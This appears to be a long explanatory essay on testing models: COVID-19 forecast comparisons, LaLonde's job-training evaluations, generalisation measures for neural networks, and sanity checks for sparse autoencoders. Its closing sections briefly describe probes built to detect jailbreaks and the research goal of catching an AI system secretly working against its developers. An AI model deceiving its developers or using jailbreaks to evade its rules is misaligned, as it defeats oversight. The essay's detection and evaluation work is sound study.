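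The baseline, which repeated last week's number, was especially hard to beat over short periods. Only 11 models had a lower average error one week ahead, compared with 19 four weeks ahead. Many teams were also overconfident. Three models gave 95% ranges that contained the true number only about a third of the time.

A model's method and data sources were a poor guide to its accuracy. The best performers included both simulations of the infection and models that mostly extended trends. Four of the seven best individual models used data beyond reported cases, hospital admissions and deaths, and three did not. The Hub never asked teams to add or remove one feature at a time, so the results don't show which features helped.

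The combined forecast did best overall, with 39% less error than the baseline. From July 2020, the Hub made it by taking the median of all the models' values for each point in the forecast, such as the upper end of the 95% range. It was the only forecast that beat the baseline in every location, and it ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time, even though it was the single best forecast less often than any other model. One reason for this consistency is presumably that a single team's wildly wrong forecast has little effect on the median. Two individual models came close, with 37% and 36% less error than the baseline, but nobody could have known in April 2020 which two those would be.

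Combining the models did little to correct the errors they shared. Most models predicted too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling, and so did the combined forecast. Hospitals most need forecasts during waves, but in some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the combined forecast's 95% ranges contained the true number less than 80% of the time.

These results support the commenter's view that people can't identify the good models by looking at them. The success rate of two-thirds is far higher than the commenter's one in a million, but the 26 models were not a random sample of everything that looks like an epidemic model. Experts built them, many of those experts revised their work as the pandemic went on, and the comparison left out teams that gave up early. Success also only required beating a forecast that repeated last week's number, which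 is a low bar.

The tournament also did not produce a single winner, because every model was the best for some combination of place and week. Each model could make up to 17,006 predictions, seemingly far more than the learning-theory formula requires, but the number of independent checks was probably much smaller. The same waves hit many states at once, and a model that misjudges a wave in one state will often misjudge it in neighboring states. Cramer and colleagues acknowledge that such correlations make rigorous comparisons difficult. The number of independent checks may have been closer to the number of waves than to the number of predictions.

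### When nobody can check in time

Thompson and Smith call a forecasting task weather-like when the same system makes many predictions and people learn the outcomes well before the system is obsolete. A weather model that produces a forecast every six hours for five years yields about 7,300 forecasts to compare with the actual weather. Predicting tomorrow's oil price is also weather-like.

In a climate-like task, people can't check the outcomes in time. Sometimes there is only one outcome, as when physicists calculated before the first nuclear test whether the explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. In other cases the answer comes too late, as with the hottest day of 2099 in an Oxford college courtyard. Thompson and Smith also count year-ahead forecasts of national output as climate-like, because the economy may change so much before the next forecast that economists need a different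 model. Repeated checks can't eliminate the bad models in such tasks, since thirty successive checks of an 80-year projection, for example, would take 2,400 years.

Some questions involve both repeated and one-time forecasts. For example, METR can check a prediction about the next AI system's time horizon within months, but a forecast of when the first superhuman coder will arrive can be checked only once, after people have already made the decisions that depended on it.

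Thompson and Smith say that researchers who test models only against other models are working in "model-land". Working there is comfortable because everything is well defined and the theorems hold, but it is dangerous to treat the results as facts about the world. Many central banks, for example, used economic models that left out the financial sector. Thompson and Smith suggest that a banking collapse like that of 2007–08 may have been impossible in those models. They use the term "Big Surprise" for an important event that a model cannot produce. No number of simulations with that model will reveal the event's probability.

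Smith and Thompson describe two ways out of model-land. One, for weather-like tasks, is to make out-of-sample predictions repeatedly and check how well they do. The record shows when to trust the model and when to ignore it. Smith and Thompson have used this approach with a network of humanitarian charities that has 72 hours after an alert to decide whether to release money. For heatwaves in Pakistan, forecasts were reliable several days ahead, early enough for the charities to act. For other disasters, Smith and Thompson expect that forecasts will sometimes contain almost no information, and say the charities should then decide on other grounds. They call it "nonsense" to use a misleading forecast because it is the best one available.

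For a climate-like task, expert judgement is needed to relate a model's results to the world. Experts consider how well the model reproduces the past, what it leaves out and how far its results are likely to apply, and then state how much they trust it. Reproducing the past is only weak evidence that a model is good enough, but failing to do so can be strong evidence that it isn't.

Thompson and Smith take their main example from the 2013 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In 90% of climate model simulations, the global average temperature in 2100 fell within a certain range. The IPCC's experts, many of whom had worked on the models, judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling within that range. Thompson and Smith contrast this with economics, where forecasters such as the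 Bank of England present the model's probabilities as the real ones. In their view, anyone who does this implicitly judges the model's structure to be perfect.

Part of their case relies on the hawkmoth effect, which they describe as nearly universal. The rebuttal by Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg weakens that part, but the distinction between the two kinds of task still holds because it depends only on whether anyone can check the forecasts in time.

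Expert judgement is a much weaker filter than repeated forecasting. The experts' large correction came from their general knowledge of what the models leave out, not from a record of past errors in forecasts that far ahead. Researchers could score the same experts on questions that are answered sooner, but success on those would again be evidence from different conditions. Even the temperature in 2100 will not show whether two-thirds was the right figure, because a temperature within the models' range would be consistent with a chance of 90% as well as one of 67%.

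## How experiments expose models that observation cannot

A model can forecast a system accurately for years and still mislead anyone who tries to change it. Suppose the 8 o'clock bus tends to run late on mornings when many passengers carry umbrellas. A rule that predicts delays by counting umbrellas could do well however many mornings an inspector checks it. But banning umbrellas wouldn't make the bus punctual, because rain causes both the umbrellas and the delay.

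Acting on a model's advice changes the conditions in which the model was accurate, which is a distribution shift. Testing whether a model can predict the effects of an action usually requires taking the action and observing the result.

### The helper who seems to delay the bus

Suppose the company puts a helper on some buses to speed up boarding. The dispatchers know which trips are busy and send most of the helpers there. After 200 trips, the records look like this:

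| | With a helper | Without a helper |
|---|---|---|
| Busy trips | 80 trips, 8 minutes late | 20 trips, 10 minutes late |
| Quiet trips | 20 trips, 2 minutes late | 80 trips, 4 minutes late |
| Average of all trips | 6.8 minutes late | 5.2 minutes late |

A helper saves two minutes on both busy and quiet trips, yet buses with a helper are on average 1.6 minutes later than buses without one. Crowding is a confounder, meaning it affects both which buses get a helper and how late they are.

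A model that predicts an average delay of 6.8 minutes with a helper and 5.2 without is right as long as the dispatchers don't change how they assign helpers. A manager who abolished the helpers because of it would expect the overall average delay to fall from 6.0 minutes to 5.2, but it would rise to 7.0. Collecting more records wouldn't help, because even ten thousand trips would only give a more precise estimate of the misleading 1.6-minute difference.

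The company could solve the problem with a randomised experiment, tossing a coin to decide which buses get a helper. Busy trips would then be about equally common in both groups, and the difference between the averages would be close to the true two minutes. The company could also compare busy trips only with busy trips and quiet trips only with quiet ones, which also gives two minutes. But this works only if someone recorded how busy each trip was, and if the dispatchers had no other reason for their choices. If they also sent helpers to drivers who sounded tired on the radio, and nobody wrote that down, the adjusted figure could still be wrong.

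Economists call the assumption behind such adjustments unconfoundedness. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, write it as

W ⊥ Y(0) | X

Here W records who received the treatment, Y(0) is the outcome each person or bus would have had without it, and X is everything on record from before the treatment. The formula means that among cases with the same X, knowing who got the treatment gives no information about Y(0). Nobody can test this directly, because nobody observes Y(0) for the treated cases.

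### LaLonde's test

Economists face this problem when they ask whether job training raises people's pay. People who enter a training programme differ from those who don't, and surveys don't record some of the differences, such as determination. Economists often compared trainees with people from national surveys and adjusted for the differences they could see. LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, tested these methods on a programme whose effect on pay had already been measured in a randomised trial.

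The National Supported Work Demonstration of the mid-1970s gave people with very poor job prospects a guaranteed job for 9 to 18 months, in small crews that met regularly with a counsellor. It admitted women on welfare, former drug addicts, former offenders and people who had left high school early. Its operator chose at random which qualified applicants got a place.

In 1979 the women who had been given a place earned an average of $4,670 and the others $3,819, so the trial's estimate of the effect was $851 a year. For men, the estimate for 1978 was $886. (All amounts are in 1982 dollars.) The standard errors are about $307 for women and $476 for men, so the true effect for men could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to $1,800.

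LaLonde then set aside the trial's control group and drew comparison groups from two national surveys, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and the Current Population Survey (CPS). People in the full surveys were much better off than the trainees. In 1975, before the training, men earned about $19,000 on average in the PSID and $14,000 in the CPS, compared with $3,000 for the trainees. He therefore also picked smaller groups that resembled the trainees more closely, such as women on welfare. This gave him eight comparison groups for women and six for men.

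He applied the standard methods to each group. These are the estimated effects of training with the two full surveys:

| Method | Women, PSID | Women, CPS | Men, PSID | Men, CPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | $851 | $851 | $886 | $886 |
| Compare later earnings | −$3,357 | −$3,363 | −$15,578 | −$8,870 |
| Also adjust for age, schooling and race | −$2,143 | −$2,650 | −$8,067 | −$4,416 |
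| Compare growth in earnings | $3,097 | $3,578 | $425 | $1,714 |
| Adjust for earlier earnings, age, schooling and race | $1,354 | $1,127 | −$2,119 | −$1,102 |
| Adjust for all recorded variables | $1,664 | $536 | −$1,228 | −$805 |

Across all the comparison groups, the estimates ran from −$3,363 to $3,578 for women and from −$15,578 to $1,714 for men. Thirty of the 42 estimates for men were negative, which would mean the training reduced their pay. When LaLonde used the trial's own control group instead, the same methods gave $833 to $883 for women and $662 to $897 for men. The methods therefore worked when the groups were already comparable, but they could not make the survey groups so.

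### Whether the usual checks found the good estimates

The full range of estimates exaggerates the danger, because no competent economist would have reported that training lowered men's earnings by $15,578 a year. The usual way to screen out bad estimates was to apply each method to earnings in 1975, before the training started. A method that makes the groups comparable should find no effect on that year's earnings. Economists now call this a placebo test.

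The check exposed the worst estimates, including the $15,578 loss. Economists also had a reason to distrust comparisons of earnings growth. People often enter training after an unusually bad year, so their earnings would partly recover anyway, and a comparison of growth counts that recovery as an effect of the training. LaLonde thought an economist would then turn to the methods that account for earlier earnings.

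Three of these methods can be compared across all the groups. Their estimates for women ranged from −$99 to $3,070, and 8 of the 24 were within one standard error of the trial's figure. Their estimates for men ranged from −$2,380 to $1,466, and only 1 of the 18 was that close. The checks had removed many bad estimates, but they couldn't show which of the remaining ones were good.

The check could also reject a correct answer. With one group of women on welfare, adjusting for age, schooling and race gave an effect of $870, $19 from the trial's estimate of $851. But the same method showed a gap of about $1,500 in the women's earnings before training, so an economist would reasonably have discarded the estimate, which was right by luck.

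A more worrying case involved 118 women who had been on welfare in 1975 and were not working when surveyed in 1976. Their earnings before training were within about $100 of the trainees', so the group passed the placebo test. All seven methods gave estimates between $2,915 and $3,145, more than three times the trial's estimate. LaLonde could not see how a researcher without the trial would know to reject them.

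Between 1975 and 1979, average earnings rose by $2,942 in the trial's control group, which had no help from the programme, but by only $665 among the 118 women. The women in the control group had applied for a job programme, so they were presumably more willing or able to work. They were also about seven years younger on average, but adjusting for age hardly changed the estimates.

A more elaborate method, developed by James Heckman, also models who joins the programme. Its estimates were generally closer to the trial's results, ranging from $439 to $1,747 for women, and LaLonde found no sign that the checks would have misled anyone using this method. The estimates for men ranged from −$1,333 to $213, still well below the trial's figure.

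LaLonde had only one year of earnings data from before the programme, so he could not test methods that need a longer history. In 1989 Heckman and Joseph Hotz defended non-experimental methods by arguing that statistical checks can rule out particularly poor ones. As Imbens and Xu point out, these checks still left no clear way to choose among the many methods that fitted the data reasonably well.

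### Better methods, and a lucky data set

The most influential reply came from Dehejia and Wahba (1998), in *Causal Effects in Non-Experimental Studies*. They had recovered LaLonde's data on men from old tapes, after finding a machine that could still read them. They used a propensity score, which is the estimated probability that a person with given characteristics belongs to the treatment group:

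e(x) = Pr(W = 1 | X = x)

A 25-year-old who left school early and has no job gets a high score, and a well-paid married man of 50 gets one close to zero. Researchers can then compare each trainee only with survey members who have a similar score. LaLonde's methods had instead extrapolated from thousands of well-paid men to estimate what an unemployed trainee would have earned without the training.

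Dehejia and Wahba reported that their estimates were close to the trial's. But they used only the men whose 1974 earnings were known, which left 185 trainees, or 62% of LaLonde's. In this smaller sample the trial's estimate was $1,794, about twice its estimate in LaLonde's sample. Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd later found that this close match did not hold in LaLonde's original sample.

Imbens and Xu repeated the exercise with ten methods, from a simple comparison of averages to machine learning. The simple comparison with the CPS men gave a loss of $8,497. The other nine all gave positive estimates, several close to $1,794. When the researchers dropped men who had no close counterpart in the other group, the estimates moved closer together and centred on the trial's figure for the remaining men, $1,911.

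The results with the PSID men were worse, with the nine methods giving estimates from $4 to $2,420. After similar trimming, the trial's estimate was $306 and all the other estimates were negative, although with so few men left the difference could have been due to chance. In LaLonde's original sample of men, most modern methods roughly agreed with one another once the groups were comparable, but most of their estimates were negative while the trial's was $886. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that they are right when they all rely on the same false assumption.

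Even the successful CPS comparison failed the placebo test. Using 1974 earnings and other characteristics, every method found a large negative "effect" of the training on 1975 earnings. This failure isn't conclusive, because the test can't adjust for 1975 earnings as the main analysis does, and those earnings may have been the missing confounder. But given the failure, a researcher without the trial would have had no good reason to trust the estimates, even though they happened to be right.

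The estimates also agreed less closely for particular kinds of men than they did on average. Imbens and Xu estimated the effect of training for men with each trainee's characteristics. The effects ranged from −$236 to $3,817 in the trial data and from −$5,667 to $7,102 in the untrimmed survey comparison, where more than a quarter were negative. A programme manager who used the survey comparison to decide whom to train could have chosen very badly, even though its average was right.

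Imbens and Xu argue that modern methods can give highly credible estimates even without an experiment, in cases like a study of Massachusetts lottery players. That study had six years of earnings from before the win, and it easily passed its placebo tests. Their data on job training show how much such estimates depend on knowing why some people received the treatment and others didn't.

### What a generalisation bound promises

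Researchers have tested the theory of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) in a similar way. The theory is meant to explain why a network that has learned to label one set of pictures also labels new ones correctly. The generalisation gap is the difference between the network's error rate on new pictures and its error rate on the ones it was trained on.

A generalisation bound is a theorem that sets an upper limit on the error rate for new examples, using only what researchers can calculate from the training data and the network. The formula behind the inspector's 170 checks gives a simple one. If a rule from a list H makes no mistakes on m independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true error rate is at most

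(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / m

This guarantee is useful for a million bus rules, but not for a fairly small network with a million parameters, each stored as 32 binary digits. There are 2^32,000,000 possible networks of this kind, so ln|H| is about 22 million. With 50,000 training pictures, the theorem guarantees only that the error rate is at most about 444. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, because no error rate can be higher than 1.

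Classical theory often replaces ln|H| with the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way. The VC dimension also tends to grow with the size of the network, so it wrongly suggests that bigger networks should generalise worse. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) noted that almost all the bounds then available were vacuous for the networks in use.

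Theorists could reasonably argue that a bound that is far too high may still depend on the right quantities, just as a thermometer that reads 50 degrees too high still shows which of two rooms is warmer. If so, the bound's main quantity, called a complexity measure, should be larger for networks that generalise worse. Other researchers had proposed measures from experimental results, without a theorem, but most had tested theirs on only a few networks.

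### Forty measures and thousands of networks

Jiang and colleagues tested about 40 measures together. They chose seven settings that a designer can adjust, such as the network's depth (the number of layers), width and learning rate, and tried three values of each. They trained a network with each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations to recognise small pictures. With repetitions and a second set of pictures, they trained more than 10,000 networks. They stopped training each network at about the same level of performance on the training data, so that differences in this level would not predict the outcome.

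They scored each measure by taking pairs of networks and checking whether the one with the higher value also had the larger gap:

τ = (pairs ranked correctly − pairs ranked wrongly) / all pairs

A perfect measure scores 1, a useless one 0, and one that always gets the order backwards −1.

This score is open to confounding. Deeper networks in the study generalised better, so a measure that did nothing except detect depth would score 0.36. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compared networks that differed in only one setting, and averaged the results over all seven settings. The depth detector then scored only 0.11. These are their results for six of the measures:

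| Measure | All pairs | One setting changed at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, relative to the size of the parameters | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Distance of the parameters from their starting values | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.43 |

The spectral bound multiplies the most that each layer can stretch its input. Published theorems relied on it, but it was negatively correlated with the generalisation gap for all seven settings, so networks with a higher bound tended to generalise better. Reversing the measure would give fairly good predictions, but the theory's explanation for them would still be wrong. The correlation for the weights' distance from their starting values also had the wrong sign, contrary to theories that networks generalise better when training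 moves them less.

About 15 of the 39 measures in the full results had negative scores when only one setting changed at a time. Only three had positive scores for all seven settings: one version of sharpness, one version of the path norm, and gradient noise. The path norm adds up the strength of all the routes through the network, and gradient noise is how much the suggested change to the parameters varies from one batch of training data to the next.

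Sharpness did best. It measures how easily small changes to the parameters spoil the network's performance on the training data. (In a network with low sharpness, most combinations of parameters are sloppy.) Jiang and colleagues built an "oracle" that was given each network's true gap with a random error of about two percentage points. Sharpness scored slightly better than this oracle when one setting changed at a time. Theory also supports sharpness, because it is closely related to PAC-Bayesian bounds, which limit the average error of many slightly altered copies of a network.

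Even so, rules of thumb sometimes beat sharpness. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, usually reduces the gap. When only dropout changed, the rule "more dropout, smaller gap" scored 0.97 and sharpness scored 0.15. For depth, the rule that deeper is better scored 0.91 and sharpness 0.82. Each rule covers just one setting, whereas sharpness is meant to apply to all of them, but a practitioner choosing a dropout setting did not need the theory.

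### Failures that averages hide

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objected to the averaging. It argued that a theory that claims to explain generalisation should work in all the conditions it covers, so researchers should look at where it does worst.

They compared pairs of designs that differed in one respect, such as a network with four layers and one with five. They trained ten networks of each design from different random starts, which gave 100 pairings for each pair of designs, and counted how often a measure wrongly predicted whether the gap would grow or shrink. They tested 24 measures this way, with about 1.6 million comparisons in all after removing differences in the gap too small to distinguish from noise.

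Each of the 24 measures was wrong every time on at least one pair of designs. Judged by its worst pair, none was better than tossing a coin, although some did well on average.

The standard is harsh because a measure that fails in just one of thousands of cases is rejected, even if it might still be useful. Dziugaite and colleagues used it to find where each measure fails. Most of the measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but in a few shallow and narrow networks, some bounds grew with more data while the actual error shrank. One PAC-Bayesian measure predicted the effect of going from three layers to four well but failed completely from four to five. Changes in width were hard to predict with any of the measures, partly because width made so little difference. Only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons remained after the researchers removed the noisy ones.

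They also gave a simple example of a bound that predicts well but fails under intervention. A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, labels an example x by the sign of w·x, where w is a list of weights. One valid bound on its error grows with the length of w, and it can track the real error closely across different data sets. But doubling every weight after training doubles the bound without changing any labels. The length of w reflects how hard the data were to separate, so it predicts the error without causing it, as the umbrellas did with the bus.

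The same doubt applies to measures that did well in the larger study. Adding layers may change both the measure and the gap, but that doesn't show that one affects the other. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged this and called their controlled comparisons only a small step towards finding causes.

The problem remained in October 2025, when *Position* (2025) argued that many generalisation measures for deep learning are fragile. It scored such measures, including several PAC-Bayesian ones, on different network designs and image datasets. The 2019 and 2020 experiments show that a measure needs testing on many networks before anyone relies on it, but they covered only small image classifiers, so they are weak evidence about the much larger language models in use in 2026.

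### How low the pass rates were

In both fields, researchers knew the right answer from a source independent of the models. Experts had published and defended many candidate models, and most did badly. The usual signs of quality were of limited help. Valid theorems supported some of the worst complexity measures, and an estimate of the effect of training could pass its checks, agree with six others and still be three times too high.

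Theory did help to narrow the candidates in both cases. Before seeing the trial, economists already had a sound reason to distrust comparisons of earnings growth, because they knew that trainees' earnings dip before training. Similarly, PAC-Bayesian theory pointed towards sharpness. But researchers needed the experiments to find out how far to trust the remaining candidates.

Neither test measures how rare good models are, because the pass rates depend heavily on the pass mark. Allowing LaLonde's three methods two standard errors instead of one raises the number of acceptable estimates from 8 to 15 of 24 for women, and from 1 to 4 of 18 for men. Many of the candidates are also variations on a few ideas rather than separate attempts. For example, several of the complexity measures use the same spectral norms, and all of LaLonde's estimates for men involve the same 297 trainees.

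More importantly, the candidates, like the COVID-19 models, were not a random sample, because experts had already thrown out most of their bad ideas before publishing. A pass rate of one in 18 could mean that good models are fairly common, or that they are extremely rare and experts are good at finding them. We can't tell which without knowing how many models the experts considered and rejected, and neither study recorded that.

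## When passing a test does not show that a model is right

Passing a test is good evidence for a model only if a wrong model would probably have failed. The number of candidates that pass isn't enough to tell us whether that is true. LaLonde's group of 118 women passed the placebo test, yet the estimates based on it were more than three times too high.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose the bus inspector gives a new timetable a 10% chance of being right, meaning close enough for passengers to plan by. She could check whether tomorrow's bus comes within 15 minutes of the stated time. A right timetable would pass this lenient test 95% of the time, and a wrong one would pass 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 such timetables, 95 of the 100 right ones would pass, and so would 810 of the 900 wrong ones. A timetable that passes therefore has a 95 in 905 chance of being right, or 10.5%, which is barely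 higher than the 10% she started with.

If wrong timetables passed only 5% of the time, just 45 of them would get through with the 95 right ones, and a pass would raise the chance to 68%. The general rule is

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | right) / P(pass | wrong)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. It is 1.06 for the lenient test and 19 for the strict one, so the inspector needs about 55 lenient passes to learn as much as she would from one strict pass. Even that number assumes the passes are independent, but a wrong timetable that passes one day because buses are rarely fifteen minutes late will pass the next day for the same reason.

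Modellers usually have a good idea of how often a correct model would pass a test, because that is why they chose the test. To learn how often a wrong model would pass, they need to run the test on something they know is wrong. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks recently did this with sparse autoencoders, one of their most popular tools.

### Sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into words and pieces of words, called tokens. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, each list has 2,304 numbers. Researchers want to know which concepts these numbers stand for, but a single number often responds to several unrelated concepts.

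The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation. It holds that a network stores each concept as a direction in the space of activations rather than as a single number, and that it can store many more concepts than it has numbers because only a few are active at once. In symbols, a list of activations x is

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

Here each f is the direction of one concept and each a is how active that concept is, which is usually zero. For example, two numbers can represent three concepts if the concepts' directions are 120 degrees apart. When only one concept is active, its direction identifies it, but when all three are equally active they cancel out. The arrangement therefore works only if that seldom happens.

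A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that researchers train to find these directions. One half, the encoder, turns the activations x into a much longer list z, whose entries are called latents. The other half, the decoder, gives each latent a direction and adds the directions up to produce a reconstruction, x̂. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

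The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term is a penalty, weighted by λ, that discourages having many active latents. Suppose the activations are (3, 4). Two latents that point along the axes can reconstruct them with strengths 3 and 4, which gives a penalty of 7λ. A single latent that points straight at (3, 4) needs a strength of only 5, which gives a penalty of 5λ. If a concept lies in that direction, the penalty favours finding it.

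A sparse autoencoder (SAE) models a neural network's activations and reconstructs them imperfectly. Nobody has a list of the network's true concepts to compare with the SAE's latents, so researchers have relied on indirect tests.

Early results were encouraging. In 2023 two teams found latents in small language models that responded to recognisable things such as DNA sequences and legal terms. Others later trained SAEs on much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. The latents passed two main tests. They reconstructed the activations fairly well, and people could understand what many of them responded to.

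An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers automated the second test. An AI model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a short description, such as "sentiment terms". A model then predicts from the description where else the latent will be active. If the predictions are accurate, the latent gets a high interpretability score.

### The same tests on random networks

A network with random parameters has learned nothing, so an SAE trained on it should do badly on any test of whether SAEs find what a network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models, on the same models before any training, and on copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers.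 As a control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of each word.

In many cases, the SAEs for random networks got interpretability scores similar to those for trained ones, while the control scored little better than chance. The reconstruction scores were often similar too. The gap between random and trained networks was larger in the smallest models and narrowed as the models grew. This may explain why Bricken and colleagues, one of the 2023 teams, found that interpretability scores did separate trained from random networks, since they compared only networks with one layer.

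A random network still receives real language, which has its own structure. If the network turns the word "Tuesday" into roughly the same numbers every time, an SAE can find a latent for "Tuesday", and an AI model can easily describe it. Heap and colleagues point out that such an SAE may be describing the random network correctly. A high score is therefore not evidence that the SAE has found something the network learned.

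But they could distinguish trained networks from random ones by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread grew from layer to layer, as it should if later layers deal with more abstract concepts. In random networks it stayed low, so most latents responded to one or a few tokens. The researchers consider this only a rough measure of abstractness, but a network that has learned nothing seems likely to fail it.

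### Random parts in the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the network. Before that, they tested SAEs on artificial activations for which they knew the right answer. They made each activation by adding up about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They then trained four leading types of SAE on these activations, and set each one to the correct number of directions and the correct number to use at once.

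When all the directions were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the true directions, with one finding only 3 of 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, which allows the same number of active latents for every input, found 99.9% of them.

In a more realistic version, some directions were far more common than others. All four types now explained about 71% of the variation. TopK found 43% of the directions and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. A fairly good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions. TopK's success in the easy case also suggests that the problem is partly how researchers train SAEs, not only the idea behind them.

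The researchers then trained SAEs on real language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B, with some parts of the SAEs restricted. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values. In another, they fixed the encoder at random values, so chance largely determined what activated each latent. In the loosest version, the decoder's directions could change, but only within a certain distance of their random starting values.

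In one of the tests, researchers edited the latents for "Paris" so that the language model placed the city in Japan, then checked that it still gave French as the language Parisians speak. The score was the average of two success rates, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving the others unchanged.

| Autoencoder | Variation explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
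| Directions kept near random | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

In another test, researchers used the single most relevant latent to classify texts, for example by topic or sentiment. An SAE with fixed random directions was right 70% of the time, the same as a fully trained one. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, a few will match almost any concept by chance. On interpretability, the SAE with nearly random directions scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

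Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing the usual tests does not show that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found meaningful concepts. The results support this, but the least constrained version is less random than it sounds. Each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to raise its similarity to another direction from 0 to 0.6 (where 1 is identical), so an SAE of this kind can still learn a good deal.

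The fully random versions did clearly worse on reconstruction and editing. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would leave all the other facts alone, so 0.72 is about twice as far above that baseline as 0.6. These two tests can therefore detect an SAE with completely random directions, which the classification test can't, but they are poor at telling a half-trained SAE from a fully trained one.

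### Practical tasks and simple baselines

Researchers can ask whether a sparse autoencoder beats a simple baseline at a useful task, instead of whether it has found the true concepts. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) chose probing, in which a small classifier uses a network's activations to answer a question about the text. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

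One study simulated a practitioner who has five standard methods and, for each task, picks the one that does best on validation data. It then let the practitioner also choose probes that use sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents, and measured on separate test data whether the final choices improved. With plenty of training data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly.

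The researchers had expected SAEs to be more useful in difficult conditions, where a probe based on a few meaningful concepts might be less easily misled. But SAE probes did not improve results on average when examples were scarce or when one answer was much rarer than the other. When some of the training labels were wrong, SAE probes did no better on average than logistic regression, a simple standard classifier. SAE probes often did worse under distribution shift, for example when the test prompts were in another language or had cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

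In a later post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels describe being "initially tricked by promising results" several times. Each time, the SAEs' advantage disappeared once they had improved the baseline enough. They had wanted SAEs to outperform the baseline, which makes their negative result more credible.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure in March 2025. They built probes to detect users with harmful intentions, including users who disguise a request with a "jailbreak", text that tricks an AI system into ignoring its rules. They trained the probes on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They expected SAE probes to do better on the new jailbreaks, since a probe limited to a few clear concepts should be less likely to learn accidental features of the training examples.

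An ordinary linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, scored 0.999 out of 1 even on the new jailbreaks. A probe that used a single SAE latent could not fit even the training data. One with about 20 latents did very well on familiar kinds of prompts but distinctly worse on new ones. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations scored only about 0.002 lower on familiar data but 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new data, so the SAE had lost information that mattered there.

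This test was hard for SAEs to win, because no method can do noticeably better than 0.999. Smith and colleagues had said in advance that coming close by a different route would also be a good sign. Afterwards they were less sure that even a perfect SAE would beat a linear probe on new data, since harmful intent, for example, may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The likelihood ratio applies to failures as well as passes, so if a perfect SAE might also have failed, the failure is weaker evidence against SAEs than it seemed.

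For this reason, the team considered other teams' results as well as its own experiment when making its decision. Those teams had found that SAEs did badly at making a network forget dangerous knowledge and at steering its behaviour. No single failure was decisive, but the team thought that clear successes would be easier to find if SAEs were a big step forward, so it moved most of its effort to other research.

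### The case for keeping them

Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues criticize the tests, but they don't think SAEs are worthless. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs may be poor tools for acting on known concepts but are especially good at revealing ones that nobody thought to look for. A probe can be trained to detect a known concept, such as harmful requests, but the training requires examples, which nobody can collect for a concept they don't know about.

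In Google DeepMind's experiment, for example, the researchers noticed while preparing their data that one of the best latents for separating harmless prompts from harmful ones responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The team corrected the data, which probably helped the linear probe that then beat the SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues used simpler methods to find similar flaws in data sets, so it is unclear how often researchers need an SAE for this.

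The distinction between known and unknown concepts is plausible and fits the published results well, but it was proposed to reconcile those results, so they cannot test it. A fair test would compare methods with simple baselines on new discovery tasks, chosen before anyone knows which method does best.

### Judging research by proxy tasks

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes the experience of Google DeepMind's interpretability team with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The team had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, but felt it had learned little about whether SAEs were a good idea, and nobody knew how much a slightly lower reconstruction error mattered.

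The team now starts from a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, such as catching a system that is secretly working against its developers. Since such systems are not available to study, the researchers choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models and that should track progress towards the goal. They ask whether success at the task would make them believe they were closer to the goal, and if not, they look for another task. This is much like asking how often a wrong model would pass a test.

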